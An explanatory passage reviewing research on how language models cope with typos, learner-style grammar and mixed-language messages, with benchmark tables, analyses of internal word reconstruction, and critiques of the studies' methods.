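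Liu and colleagues simulated non-native grammar with *Trans-EnV* (2025), a tool that rewrites standard English into other varieties. At the beginner level they chose, it drops articles, breaks subject–verb agreement, changes word order and simplifies sentences and vocabulary. It has settings based on eight first languages, including Arabic and French. These settings are sets of rules, and Liu and colleagues stress that they don't represent how any group writes.

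The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems:

| Model | Clean | Typos 0.1 | Typos 0.4 | Typos 0.7 | French-informed grammar | Arabic-informed grammar | Arabic-informed grammar and typos 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.8 | 95.5 | 94.3 | 91.0 | 87.4 | 71.7 | 64.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.5 | 94.1 | 92.2 | 88.9 | 85.7 | 69.6 | 62.5 |
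| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.2 | 85.1 | 79.0 | 68.1 | 75.1 | 60.2 | 44.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9 | 74.2 | 69.2 | 58.1 | 65.5 | 54.5 | 37.2 |

Typos at a rate of 0.1 lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by only 1.3 points. Liu and colleagues ran no significance tests, so a difference that small could be partly chance. The Arabic-informed grammar lowered the model's accuracy by 25.1 points, more than four times the drop from the heaviest typos.

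The researchers test whether the two kinds of error make each other worse by calculating an interaction score, δ = (G + T) − J, where G is the drop in accuracy from grammar alone, T the drop from typos alone and J the drop from both together. For GPT-5.2 with Arabic-informed grammar and a typo rate of 0.7, the separate drops are 25.1 and 5.8 points, which add up to 30.9. The joint drop is 32.2, so δ is −1.3, meaning accuracy fell slightly more than the sum of the separate drops. For Qwen2.5-7B, the same calculation gives 27.0 + 19.1 − 43.2 = +2.9, so accuracy fell slightly less than the sum.

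Adding the two separate losses is a questionable way to predict their combined effect, because a model cannot lose the same question twice. Another way is to assume that typos reduce the score by the same proportion whatever the grammar. With typos alone, GPT-5.2 keeps 94% of its clean score. Applying that percentage to its score with non-native grammar alone, 71.7, predicts 67.4 with both problems, but it scored 64.6. For Qwen2.5-7B, the same method predicts 47.0, and it scored 44.0. Both models therefore score about three points lower than predicted, and the apparent difference between them disappears.

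The relative harm from typos and non-native grammar also depends on the task. On IFEval, where a program checks whether replies follow explicit instructions, heavy typos lowered GPT-5.2's score by 25.5 points and non-native grammar lowered it by 14.1. DeepSeek-V3.2's score fell by 19.2 and 0.6 points, respectively. A typo in a word that the reply must contain can change the instruction, which may explain why typos matter so much more on IFEval than in maths.

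### How much of the loss is lost information

Members of the Harvard team compared a sample of altered prompts with the originals and counted a prompt as intact only if it kept its meaning and the key information needed for the task. Between 60.0% and 73.3% of the grammar rewrites were intact, depending on the language setting. Of the prompts with typos, 88.3% were intact at a typo rate of 0.1, 76.7% at 0.4 and 63.3% at 0.7. *Trans-EnV* reports that human evaluators confirmed the linguistic validity of its rewrites, but a rewrite can be convincing learner English and still change the meaning of the question.

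The grammar rewrites also appear to have removed information, because the loss depends heavily on the rewrite and hardly at all on the model. Arabic-informed grammar lowered the four models' scores by 25.1, 25.9, 27.0 and 22.4 points, in the order of the table. French-informed grammar lowered them by 9.4, 9.8, 12.1 and 11.4. Similarly, strong and weak models both did worse when Akli and colleagues deleted constraints from programming tasks.

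Heavy typos produced a different pattern, lowering accuracy by 5.8 and 6.6 points for the two large models and by about 19 points for each of the small ones. All four read the same misspelled questions, so most of the questions the small models began to miss must still have been answerable from the text, unless the large models remembered the problems, which have been public since 2021.

Subtracting the share of damaged prompts from the accuracy losses doesn't isolate the models' sensitivity to form. The raters found 37% of the heaviest typo versions damaged, yet GPT-5.2 lost only 5.8 points on maths. One reason is that the raters' figure is an average over six benchmarks, and only 10 of their 45 original prompts came from GSM8K. A model may also guess a missing detail correctly. For future work, Liu and colleagues propose scoring models only on prompts that people have judged intact, which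 would better separate the effect of damaged prompts from sensitivity to form.

The limit on answer length also complicates the results, because the models had 100 tokens for each maths problem and a reply without a readable final answer counted as wrong. A model that began by working out what an odd sentence meant could have run out of tokens before solving the problem.

### Errors modelled on real learners

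Studies that imitate learners' documented mistakes mostly find smaller losses. In *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026), Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues inserted wrong articles, prepositions, verb forms and spellings in the proportions found in collections of learners' writing. The models had to identify which of two people a pronoun referred to. Across five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, average accuracy fell by about 2 points when errors affected 10% of tokens and by about 5 points at 20%.

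The loss was greater when the correct answer went against a gender stereotype. In "The carpenter stopped the housekeeper and helped him", "him" refers to the housekeeper, and a Mistral model got this right in all ten attempts. Errors that changed the ending to "and at help him" made the grammar harder to follow, and the model relied on the stereotype instead. It chose the carpenter in eight of ten attempts, explaining that "housekeeper" usually refers to a woman. When "him" was replaced with "her" and the errors were kept, it still chose the housekeeper every time.

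Wrong prepositions increased this reliance on stereotypes the most, and wrong or missing articles the least. This is probably because a wrong preposition often removes information about how the people and things in a sentence relate to each other, while a reader can usually do without "the".

Where the errors occur also matters. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that errors in the sentence itself increased the bias, while errors confined to the standard instructions around it usually did not. In *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2026) altered only the instruction, not the text to be translated. Six models coped well with simplified phrasing such as "Make this text in German from English". Misspelled instructions did more harm, mainly by making the models add unwanted text or answer in the wrong language. The choice of instruction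 mattered more than most realistic errors in it. The models often produced valid translations even when the instruction was illegible, because the language names and the text were intact.

This helps explain why simplified phrasing had a small effect while the loss at Harvard was 25 points. A translation model can infer its task from the two language names, but when a maths problem loses a condition, nothing else in the problem supplies it.

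In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) took requests for writing that people had sent to chatbots in Chinese and had a language model translate them into English. The translations varied across four levels of skill on five scales, including content, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling, punctuation and formatting). Human raters gave them 4.13 out of 5 for keeping the meaning. Then 34 open models answered a sample of the requests, and another model rated the quality of the replies out of 5. Each step up on a scale was associated with a rise of 0.04 to 0.14 points in that rating, compared with about 0.21 points for a tenfold increase in model size.

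Content and mechanics had the largest effects. A low content score means vague ideas and few details, so the content effect again reflects missing information. Grammar mattered less, and when Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of requests with similar meanings, those with better grammar were associated with slightly worse replies. The models rarely copied spelling mistakes, but their replies tended to match the organisation and vocabulary of the request. A learner who sends a misspelled, disorganised request for help with an email may therefore get one that is correctly spelled but poorly organised.

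All of these studies use programs to generate their errors. For *Native Design Bias*, Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024) instead collected over 12,000 annotations from 124 native and non-native speakers of English. They found that performance differed between the two groups, and between native speakers from Western countries and other native speakers. Replies to non-native speakers got worse when the model recognised, or was told, that the user wasn't a native speaker. Part of the gap may therefore come from what a model assumes about the writer, which tests with generated errors cannot measure.

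### Which typo rates resemble ordinary typing

A rate of 0.1 puts two typos into the 16-word question about cooked rice, 0.4 puts in six, and 0.7 puts in eleven. The misspelled version at the start of this reference has four, a rate of 0.25. In every language Zhao and colleagues checked, human judges found text less natural as the rate rose. Liu and colleagues describe 0.7 as a severe stress test, not everyday typing.

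Learners' writing typically has errors in 10% to 20% of tokens, counting both grammar and spelling, according to Marcuzzi and colleagues. In text messages, about a quarter of words depart from standard spelling, though many are probably deliberate abbreviations. Results at a noise level of 0.1 are therefore the best available guide to how models handle a careless typist, while results at 0.4 and above mainly show how a model breaks down.

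Schmidtová and colleagues set their error rate per character, so the share of words containing an error is higher than the rate itself. If each letter has a 10% chance of an error, a five-letter word has a 41% chance of containing at least one. At 40%, the top of the range they consider natural, the chance is 92%. They associate the upper end with less proficient writers, including children.

Even an error rate of 0.1 is high for an average message. Only 9% of WaLLM's typed queries had spelling errors, while almost every question in a test at 0.1 has one. If 9% of maths questions had errors at that rate and the rest were clean, accuracy over all questions would fall by about 0.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 0.2 for Llama-3-8B. For a user who made errors at that rate in every question, it would fall by 1.3 points with GPT-5.2 and 2.7 with Llama-3-8B.

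## What happens inside a model when a word is misspelled?

A misspelling usually splits a word into unfamiliar tokens, and the early layers of the model combine those tokens into something close to the intended word. Later layers work with the result. This process handles many typos in ordinary words well, but it can't correct a mistyped number, because "84" is as valid a number as "48".

### How a model rejoins the pieces

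A language model is a stack of layers (Llama 2 7B has 32). It represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer updates the vectors in two steps. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network transforms each vector separately.

In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) gave models dictionary definitions and asked for the word. One definition was "a young swan", for "cygnet". "Young" is a single token, but a stray "e" turns it into "youneg", which splits into "you" and "neg". The model processes text left to right, so the vector for "you" can't contain anything about "neg", and the model can combine the two pieces only starting at "neg".

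In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) studied this step by artificially splitting correctly spelled words. They compared the vector at the last piece with the one the model produces when the same word is a single token. A close match means the model has rebuilt the word. When Llama 2 7B received "advanced" as "ad" and "vanced", it predicted sensible next words such as "technology". When it received "advance" and "d", its predictions included "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

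To find out which parts of the network combine a word's pieces, researchers copied the output of one part from a successful run into a failed one. For example, the model rebuilds "poor" well from "po" and "or", but it rebuilds "error" badly from "err" and "or". Across thousands of such pairs, which share their last piece, copying the attention output of the second layer moved the failed run 53% of the way towards the other word. In pairs that share their first piece, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output did almost nothing, while copying the feed-forward output moved the result 53% of the way. Attention therefore carries information about the earlier piece to the last one, where the feed-forward network combines the two. All twelve models in the study followed this pattern. Llama 2 needed only about the first fifth of its layers, even for words split into six pieces.

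These words were oddly split but spelled correctly, so the experiment shows how a model rejoins the pieces of a word, not how it handles a wrong letter. A model may have trouble telling the two problems apart. In *Broken Tokens?* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B scored over 90% on a test of repeating oddly split words, but did no better than chance at distinguishing odd splits from misspellings.

The best evidence that later layers depend on the rebuilt word comes from a harsher test in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fed questions to models one character at a time and checked at each layer whether the original words could be read from the vectors. In Gemma 2 9B, about 97% could, and accuracy on a set of school science questions fell by only 3.5 points. The researchers then subtracted the recovered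 words from the vectors. Accuracy dropped substantially when they started in the early layers, but hardly at all when they started late, presumably because the model had already used the words by then. They could also recover fewer words when they blocked attention between the letters of a word in the first layers.

Recovery only partly explains robustness. On the same questions, Qwen2.5 7B recovered 54% of the words and lost 2.3 points, while Llama 3.2 3B recovered 70% but lost 35.8 points. Recovery tracks robustness more closely within a model family, where stronger recovery in the early layers went with smaller losses.

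### Spelling or context

People often use the rest of a sentence to guess a word they can't make out. Language models seem to do this less than one might expect. In *Word Form Matters*, Chenxi Wang and colleagues (2025) scrambled the inner letters of long words, turning "relationship" into "relatinioshp", and tracked how closely the vector at the word's last piece matched the original word's vector across the model's layers. In three Llama models, words with a quarter of their inner letters scrambled recovered almost completely by the final layer. Fully scrambled words reached a similarity of only about 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match. Blanking out the rest of the sentence made little difference in either case.

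The sentence usually contains enough information to identify a scrambled word. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, found that only 0.12% of the distinct words in a large British corpus become identical to another word when the order of their inner letters is ignored, as "form" and "from" do. When they hid such words and had BERT, an older language model, choose between the candidates from context alone, it chose correctly 96.6% of the time. But BERT uses the words on both sides of the gap, while a Llama model has only the preceding text when it reaches a scrambled word. The Llama model could still work out the meaning at a later token, which a measurement at the word itself would miss.

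Tsuji and colleagues argue that context matters more. They looked for typo neurons, units in the feed-forward networks that are more active for misspelled words than for correctly spelled ones, including those split into as many pieces. All three model families they tested had many of these neurons in the middle layers, which earlier research associates with combining information from the wider text. This evidence is indirect because they did not test what happens when the context is removed.

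In the smallest Gemma 2 model, switching off the 0.5% of neurons that responded most to typos lowered accuracy on definitions with one typo from 86% to 73%, while switching off random neurons had no such effect. Accuracy on clean definitions also fell, from 100% to 84%, so these neurons evidently help process language in general and aren't dedicated to correcting spelling. The evidence is weaker for typo heads, the attention heads that responded most to typos. Switching them off in the largest Gemma 2 model did less damage than switching off the same number of random heads.

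### How much damage reaches the answer

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) connects these internal effects to wrong answers. The researchers altered prompts in three ways. Keyboard errors replace a letter with one from a neighbouring key ("expkains" for "explains"), swaps exchange two adjacent letters ("meltde" for "melted"), and filler adds phrases such as "um" or "you know". At a rate of 0.1, keyboard errors and swaps each affect one word in ten.

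Four open models answered 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks: BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), PIQA (everyday physical tasks), HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation) and GSM8K (school maths). OpenAI's models answered 100 questions from each, without the filler version. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at a rate of 0.1.

| Model | All four, clean | All four, keyboard | All four, swaps | Maths, clean | Maths, keyboard | Maths, swaps | Maths, filler |
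|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 97 | 93 | 82 | – |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning mode | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 | 96 | 87 | 73 | – |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 79.8 | 81.8 | 85 | 81 | 67 | – |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 86.9 | 73.2 | 70.2 | 84.5 | 70.6 | 56.9 | 84.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.4 | 68.0 | 63.2 | 80.4 | 72.9 | 58.6 | 80.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 | 55.0 | 53.9 | 69.8 | 51.8 | 42.0 | 70.9 |
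| Mistral 7B | 58.8 | 47.6 | 45.9 | 39.7 | 27.6 | 20.1 | 37.8 |

At this rate, filler never lowered an open model's score by more than 1.9 points on any of the four benchmarks. "Um" and "you know" are common tokens, and adding them doesn't change the tokens of the other words. Typos did far more harm, and in maths, swaps hurt every model more than keyboard errors did. At a rate of 0.3, either kind of typo cut the open models' average accuracy from 74% to below 40%.

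In reasoning mode, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Keyboard errors lowered GPT-5.4's average score by 14.7 points with reasoning and 9.3 without, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies the damage. That is a strong conclusion to draw from 100 questions per benchmark. Most of the difference comes from HellaSwag, where the drop was 23 points with reasoning and 6 without. Averaged over the other three benchmarks, the drops were 12.0 and 10.3 points, and on PIQA the drop was smaller with reasoning. Still, reasoning failed to remove the loss in these tests, particularly in maths with swapped characters.

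### Splitting, length and attention

Typos also make prompts longer, because the misspelled words split into more tokens. To separate the two effects, Zhu and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B 500 maths problems in five versions:

| Version | Average tokens | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 59 | 69.4% |
| Filler | 63 | 68.6% |
| Neutral padding | 62 | 66.2% |
| Keyboard errors | 62 | 64.2% |
| Swaps | 62 | 68.2% |

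The study compares keyboard errors with neutral padding of the same length and attributes the extra loss to word splitting. But the gap is only 2 points, or ten problems out of 500, and swaps scored higher than the padding even though they split words just as much. The control experiment also reproduces only a small part of the loss it is meant to explain. In the main experiment, the same model at the same typo rate lost 18 points on these maths problems with keyboard errors and 28 with swaps, compared with 5.2 and 1.2 in the control experiment.

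A larger analysis supports the splitting explanation better. Among 4,160 cases where a model had answered the clean version correctly, more splitting went with more wrong answers, and the link got stronger after adjusting for length. But those cases combine typo rates from 0.05 to 0.3, so part of the link may exist only because prompts with more typos are harder.

Splitting also draws a disproportionate share of the model's attention to the misspelled tokens, an effect the researchers call attention diversion. In one maths problem, keyboard errors raised the token count from 48 to 63, and the misspelled pieces received 67% of the attention in four middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The model answered 4, a number copied from the problem, instead of 14. This is an extreme case, since misspelled pieces received an average of 7.7% of the model's attention across all layers at the same typo rate.

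Reducing the attention diverted to the misspelled pieces made accuracy worse, by up to 31 points in maths, probably because the model needs those pieces to work out the word.

The study's most informative experiment restores attention and token content separately. The researchers ran each maths problem in its clean and swapped versions and recorded the attention pattern from the clean run. They then reran the swapped version with that pattern, with the clean tokens' starting vectors, or with both. The table shows how much of the lost accuracy each change recovered. Negative numbers mean the change lowered accuracy further.

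| Restored | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | −41% | −25% | −59% | −164% |
| Token content only | +56% | +25% | −27% | +21% |
| Both | +71% | +54% | +45% | −50% |

Typos had lowered Llama's score by 34 points. Restoring attention alone lowered it by about 14 more, while restoring both attention and the content it retrieves recovered about 24. Correct attention is of little use if it retrieves the wrong content, and correct content helps less without correct attention. In all four models, restoring both helped significantly more than the sum of the separate effects.

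Each result comes from only 100 problems. The Qwen figures are especially uncertain because typos lowered that model's score by just 14 points, so a small change becomes a large percentage. The method is also approximate because it has to fit an attention pattern from one sequence of tokens onto a longer one, and that mismatch may cause some of the harm from restoring attention alone.

### Why a typo in a number is worst

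The amount of diverted attention does not predict the harm. Llama's attention shifted less in maths than on BoolQ, but its maths score fell much further. Zhu and colleagues therefore examined what the typos had changed in 237 cases where a model had solved the clean problem and was then given a version with swaps. When a swap altered a numeral, 77% of the answers became wrong, compared with 33% otherwise. Once they accounted for this, neither the share of misspelled tokens nor the diverted attention predicted the outcome.

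A reader can usually infer "melted" from "meltde" and the rest of the sentence. But if a typo changes 48 eggs to 84 in a math problem, no reader, however skilled, can recover the original number from the text. A model may solve the altered problem correctly and still be marked wrong. Zhu and colleagues describe their typos as preserving meaning, but swapping digits changes the task, so this kind of error should be treated as missing information.

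This may also explain why, in maths, swaps did more harm than keyboard errors. Swapping two different digits always produces another number, while hitting a key next to "4" can produce "r", which is visibly wrong.

In a more direct test, the researchers used maths problems that contain an irrelevant sentence. Typos in the relevant part lowered accuracy by 21 points, compared with 2.5 points for typos in an equally long irrelevant part. The smaller drop could be due to chance, although the typos in the irrelevant part also diverted the model's attention.

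Results with other kinds of error also suggest that splitting alone does little harm. Scanner-style character confusions split words more than swaps did, but Llama 3.3 70B still solved 91 of 100 maths problems with them, compared with 95 on clean text and 79 with swaps. Sound-alike errors from speech recognition caused no extra splitting and lowered the score by 2 points. The researchers suggest that scanning errors do less harm because they produce pieces the model has seen before. Another possible explanation is that scanning errors are less likely than swaps to turn one plausible number into another.

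### Attempts at repair

Zhu and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the effect of typos on the model's answers. They corrected the prompt with a spelling checker, warned the model to expect errors, had the model rewrite the prompt before answering it (self-repair), and had the much larger Llama 3.3 70B do the rewriting. The table shows the change in Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy, in percentage points, compared with leaving the typos in place.

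| Repair | BoolQ, keyboard | BoolQ, swaps | Maths, keyboard | Maths, swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling checker | +3 | −1 | +2 | −4 |
| Warning about errors | −15 | −8 | −4 | −7 |
| Self-repair | −60 | −62 | +8 | 0 |
| Rewriting by the 70B model | +8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each test had 100 questions, and the spelling checker changed the score by one to four answers, which could easily be chance. Self-repair clearly failed on BoolQ, where the model rewrote parts of the passage that the question depended on and accuracy fell from 73% to 13%. The stronger rewriter avoided this but helped in only one of the four tests.

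The researchers also built a defense that works on individual words. It flags a word that is rare, unexpected in its context or split into unusually many tokens, then replaces it with a common word that differs by at most two letters. Detection worked fairly well, with an F1 score (which combines misses and false alarms) of 0.77 to 0.81, but the repair step restored only about two thirds of the misspelled words, and 22% to 25% of its repairs were false. Across four models and two benchmarks, the defense produced no significant gain and one significant loss. A wrong correction can be worse than the typo, because a misspelling is a visible sign of an error, while a fluent substitute changes the meaning without any such sign. The defense can't detect a swapped numeral, because the result is still a normal number, and no dictionary contains the right one.

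An oracle, a repair program that knows the original text, replaced the misspelled tokens with the clean ones and restored accuracy completely. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's reasoning is intact and only its input is damaged. The result was guaranteed, though, because a model that receives the clean tokens is answering the clean prompt. The test shows how much accuracy a perfect repair could restore, but not whether such a repair is possible. The researchers put more hope in changes to training and in models that can fall back on single characters.

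### Why other tests find smaller losses

Liu and colleagues at Harvard found far smaller losses on GSM8K than Zhu and colleagues did at the same typo rate. In the Harvard study, Llama 3 8B lost 2.7 points and GPT-5.2 lost 1.3. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, the similar Llama 3.1 8B lost 18 points with keyboard errors and 28 with swaps, and GPT-5.4 without reasoning lost 4 and 15, respectively.

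The main reason is probably that the two studies treat numbers differently. Liu and colleagues used MulTypo, which leaves numbers unchanged, while Zhu and colleagues used a generator that picks words at random, including numbers. If a generator alters four random words in a 40-word problem that contains four numbers, it has about a 36% chance of altering at least one number. Neither study used messages typed by real users, so neither shows how often people mistype numbers.

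Typos in numerals can't account for all of the difference. A third of the correct answers became wrong even when no numeral was hit, and keyboard errors lowered the open models' scores by 14 to 17 points on PIQA, whose questions rarely depend on a number. Part of the remainder may come from how the typos were generated. MulTypo's errors follow human typing habits, while Zhu and colleagues chose which letters to alter at random. When Zhao and colleagues compared generators at a typo rate of 0.1, a small Gemma model scored 53.8 in maths with MulTypo's errors and 46.9 with errors that ignored the keyboard layout.

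## What changes when one message mixes languages?

When a message mixes English with another language, models usually do worse than if it were all in English, but often better than if it were all in the other language. Much of the effect therefore comes from how well a model handles each language, though mixing itself seems to reduce performance slightly. Models also often reply in a language the user didn't want.

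### How bilingual people mix languages

Code-switching means using two or more languages within one message or conversation. Usually one language, the matrix language, supplies the grammar, and the writer inserts words from the other, the embedded language. In "How long can I keep arroz cocido en la nevera before it becomes unsafe to eat?", English is the matrix language and Spanish is the embedded one. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) gives versions of one question with English and Korean as the matrix language. "Who wrote 오만과 편견?" uses the Korean title of *Pride and Prejudice* in an English sentence, while "누가 Pride and Prejudice를 썼나요?" uses the English title in a Korean sentence and adds the Korean object marker 를.

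According to a linguistic theory called the equivalence constraint, people switch languages within a sentence where the word order of both languages fits. English puts the adjective first in "white house" and Spanish puts it last in "casa blanca", so the theory predicts that bilingual people will avoid "the white casa". People also switch between sentences, for example by pasting in an English paragraph and asking about it in Korean.

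Many people write one language in another's script. *The Invisible Gap* (2026) gives the example "aap kaise hain", which is Hindi for "how are you?" in Roman letters. Only the script has changed, since every word is Hindi. But people often romanize and code-switch together. *Indi-RomCoM* (Das, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Yeh loan ke liye mujhe kya karna padega?" ("What do I have to do to get this loan?"), which uses the English word "loan" in a romanized Hindi sentence.

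Romanized messages can outnumber those in the native script. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) sampled WhatsApp messages to a maternal health organisation in India. More than 80% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu ones were in Roman letters, but most Kannada, Marathi and Nepali messages were in native script. Romanized Hindi has no standard spelling, and *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* (2025) notes that people spell the same phrase in several ways.

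*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* studies models switching languages in their own reasoning, which is different from users mixing languages in a message.

### The code-mixing index

The code-mixing index measures how mixed a text is:

100 × (1 − words in the main language ÷ all words that belong to a language)

Suppose someone writes "Priya, meeting kal hai ya parson? Please mujhe confirm karna" ("Priya, is the meeting tomorrow or the day after? Please confirm with me"). Six of the ten words are Hindi, three are English ("meeting", "please" and "confirm") and one is a name. The index leaves out the name because it belongs to neither language, so the score is 100 × (1 − 6/9), or 33.3.

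A text in one language scores 0. With two languages the index can't exceed 50, because at least half the words are in the main language. The index ignores word order, so six Hindi words followed by three English ones would also score 33.3. Its accuracy depends on correct language labels. "Parson" is Hindi for "the day after tomorrow" here, but it is also an English word, and labelling it as English would raise the index to 44.4.

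Some studies use a variant that adds the number of switches to the number of words outside the main language, then divides by the total number of words. The message to Priya has five switches, so it scores (4 + 5) / 10, or 0.9, if the name counts as a word. Figures from the two formulas aren't comparable.

### How much mixed questions cost

*Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) introduces CodeMixQA, a set of factual questions in matched versions. The researchers had GPT-5.2 mix about 1,000 English questions with 12 other languages. Bengali, Hindi, Marathi and Urdu each appear in both native script and romanized form, so there are 16 variants. Each variant has four versions of every question. One switches words at random, one aims for natural switching, and the other two do the same but keep either English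 grammar or the other language's grammar.

The table shows average scores for eleven models, along with native speakers' ratings of the questions out of 5.

| Version | Model score | Naturalness | Meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| English original | 16.9 | – | – |
| Random switches | 14.5 | 3.53 | 4.27 |
| Natural switches | 14.6 | 3.68 | 4.22 |
| English grammar | 14.9 | 2.99 | 3.98 |
| Other language's grammar | 14.4 | 3.88 | 4.45 |

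The scores are low because the questions are hard even in English. Mixing languages lowered them by 2.3 points on average. Winata and colleagues report a loss of about 11%, close to the average of the models' relative drops. The losses varied widely between models. GPT-4.1's score fell from 40.1 to 36.8 and that of the larger of OpenAI's two open models from 28.3 to 22.2, while the smallest Qwen model's score barely changed.

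Some of the loss occurs because mixing the languages changed what the questions meant. For Toba Batak, an Indonesian language, raters gave the mixed questions less than 3 out of 5 for keeping the meaning. Changed meaning doesn't explain the differences between versions, though, because the English-grammar version kept the meaning worst and still got the best model scores. The version people found most natural got the lowest model scores, so a test built from English sentences with foreign words dropped in probably underestimates the loss on real messages.

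Winata and colleagues also report that scores dropped less when languages were mixed more densely, but the evidence is weak. The version that kept English grammar was also the most densely mixed in 7 of the 12 language pairs, so either the grammar or the density could explain its higher score. It scored only half a point above the lowest-scoring version and was the best mixed version for just 5 of the 11 models.

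Das and colleagues deliberately varied the density of mixing and found the opposite. They replaced increasing amounts of the English in 700 tasks with romanized Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati or Tamil. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.7% in English and 63.4%, 61.9% and 61.2% at the three levels of mixing, so most of the loss came with the lightest mixing. This test is also confounded, because each level contains more of a language that the models probably know less well. The study also lists identical results for three different models, which is probably an error, so its smaller differences may be unreliable.

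### Foreign words in English, and English words in other languages

In *Lost in the Mix*, Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested mixing in both directions. They replaced nouns in English tests of reading, general knowledge and inference with Arabic, German, French or Chinese nouns, and put English nouns into the same tests in those four languages. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for English and Arabic.

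| Model | English | English with Arabic nouns | Arabic with English nouns | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 54 | 47 | 45 | 37 |
| Mistral 7B | 57 | 47 | 48 | 35 |
| Qwen 7B | 61 | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Allam 7B | 58 | 55 | 52 | 51 |
| Llama 8B | 59 | 48 | 44 | 38 |
| Llama 70B | 70 | 66 | 66 | 61 |
| Qwen 72B | 69 | 65 | 66 | 63 |

Mixing Arabic nouns into English text lowered every model's score, while mixing English nouns into Arabic text raised it. Scores for both mixtures fell between those for English alone and Arabic alone, often within a point or two of each other, so whether mixing appears to hurt or help depends on which single language it is compared with. The gain from English nouns was largest for Mistral, whose Arabic is weak, and only 1 point for Allam, a model built for Arabic.

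The results for French suggest that mixing languages also lowers scores in itself. Qwen 72B did about equally well in English (69%) and French (68%), but scored only 65% on English with French nouns. Clumsy noun replacements may account for some of that gap.

Adding more languages didn't reliably lower accuracy. On general knowledge questions, Llama 70B's accuracy fell from 77% in English to 72% with Arabic and Chinese nouns, 70% with French and German nouns, and 70% with nouns from all four languages.

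### Mixing whole parts of a question

*MUBENCH* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) mixes languages in larger units of text. The benchmark has every question in 61 languages. Its mixed version starts from the English question and gives each part (the instruction, the question itself and the answer options) a 50% chance of appearing in another language. This resembles a user pasting in foreign text more than one switching languages mid-sentence.

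Han and colleagues compared each model's score on mixed-language questions with its average score across single languages. Small models often did better on the mixed questions, but the gap in favour of single languages widened with model size. The small models had an advantage on mixed questions because about half of each one stays in English, while the single-language average consists almost entirely of other languages.

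Larger models should have had the same advantage, because most of them also did much better in English than in other languages. Instead, they tended to do worse on the mixture, which is evidence that switching languages itself lowers performance. But larger models don't necessarily lose more than small ones when a user adds foreign words to an English message. In the experiments by Mohamed and colleagues, foreign nouns lowered the two largest models' scores by 3 to 4 points and Llama 8B's by 7 to 11.

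### Search with mixed queries

Many chatbots search a document collection before they answer, so a poor search can leave the model without the facts it needs. In *Code-Switching Information Retrieval*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested search models on mixed-language queries. Three of the researchers, all native Chinese speakers with professional proficiency in English and Japanese, rewrote English queries by hand as English–Chinese and English–Japanese mixtures. The documents stayed in English.

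The table shows the English–Chinese results for two collections, one of arguments on debate topics and one of Covid research. Scores are out of 100, and a search scores higher when it puts relevant documents near the top of its first ten results.

| Search model | Debates, English | Debates, mixed | Covid, English | Covid, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 60.3 | 37.7 | 55.6 | 46.4 |
| e5-large-v2 | 42.5 | 22.9 | 66.6 | 50.4 |
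| Arctic-Embed-m-v2.0 | 65.3 | 48.5 | 80.5 | 74.2 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 75.8 | 68.6 | 94.7 | 89.7 |

BM25 counts matching words, so it can't connect a Chinese word in the query with an English document. The other three compare embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. e5-large-v2 was trained mainly on English, and its embeddings of the mixed queries clustered separately from those of the original queries. The multilingual Arctic and Qwen models lost less, but even the largest Qwen model lost 5 to 7 points on these collections.

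Losses were smaller in a collection where each query describes a short program and the search must find its code. The largest Qwen model scored about 99 there with either kind of query.

### Why mixed messages are harder

A mixed message could be harder for a model because the foreign words split into many tokens, because the model handles one of the languages poorly, or because the script is unusual. Part of the loss could also come from the tests themselves, if their sentences are unlike anything a bilingual person would write.

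In the search study, Zeng and colleagues tested the effect of token splitting by adding whole Chinese or Japanese words to the vocabularies of two English search models, so that these words no longer split. The change recovered between 60% and 70% of the average loss for Chinese, and about 35% to 40% for Japanese. But they also gave each new word a starting vector based on its English translation. The experiment can't separate the effect of this translation information from the effect of better tokenization, so splitting could account for much less of the loss than these figures suggest.

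Park and colleagues provide the best test of weak language knowledge. They took mixed questions from CodeMixQA and compared four matched versions of each, covering nine languages besides English. The scores measure how closely the models' answers overlap with the reference answers, averaged over ten models:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| English | 14.8 |
| Mixed, English grammar | 11.3 |
| Mixed, other language's grammar | 8.7 |
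| Other language only | 6.7 |

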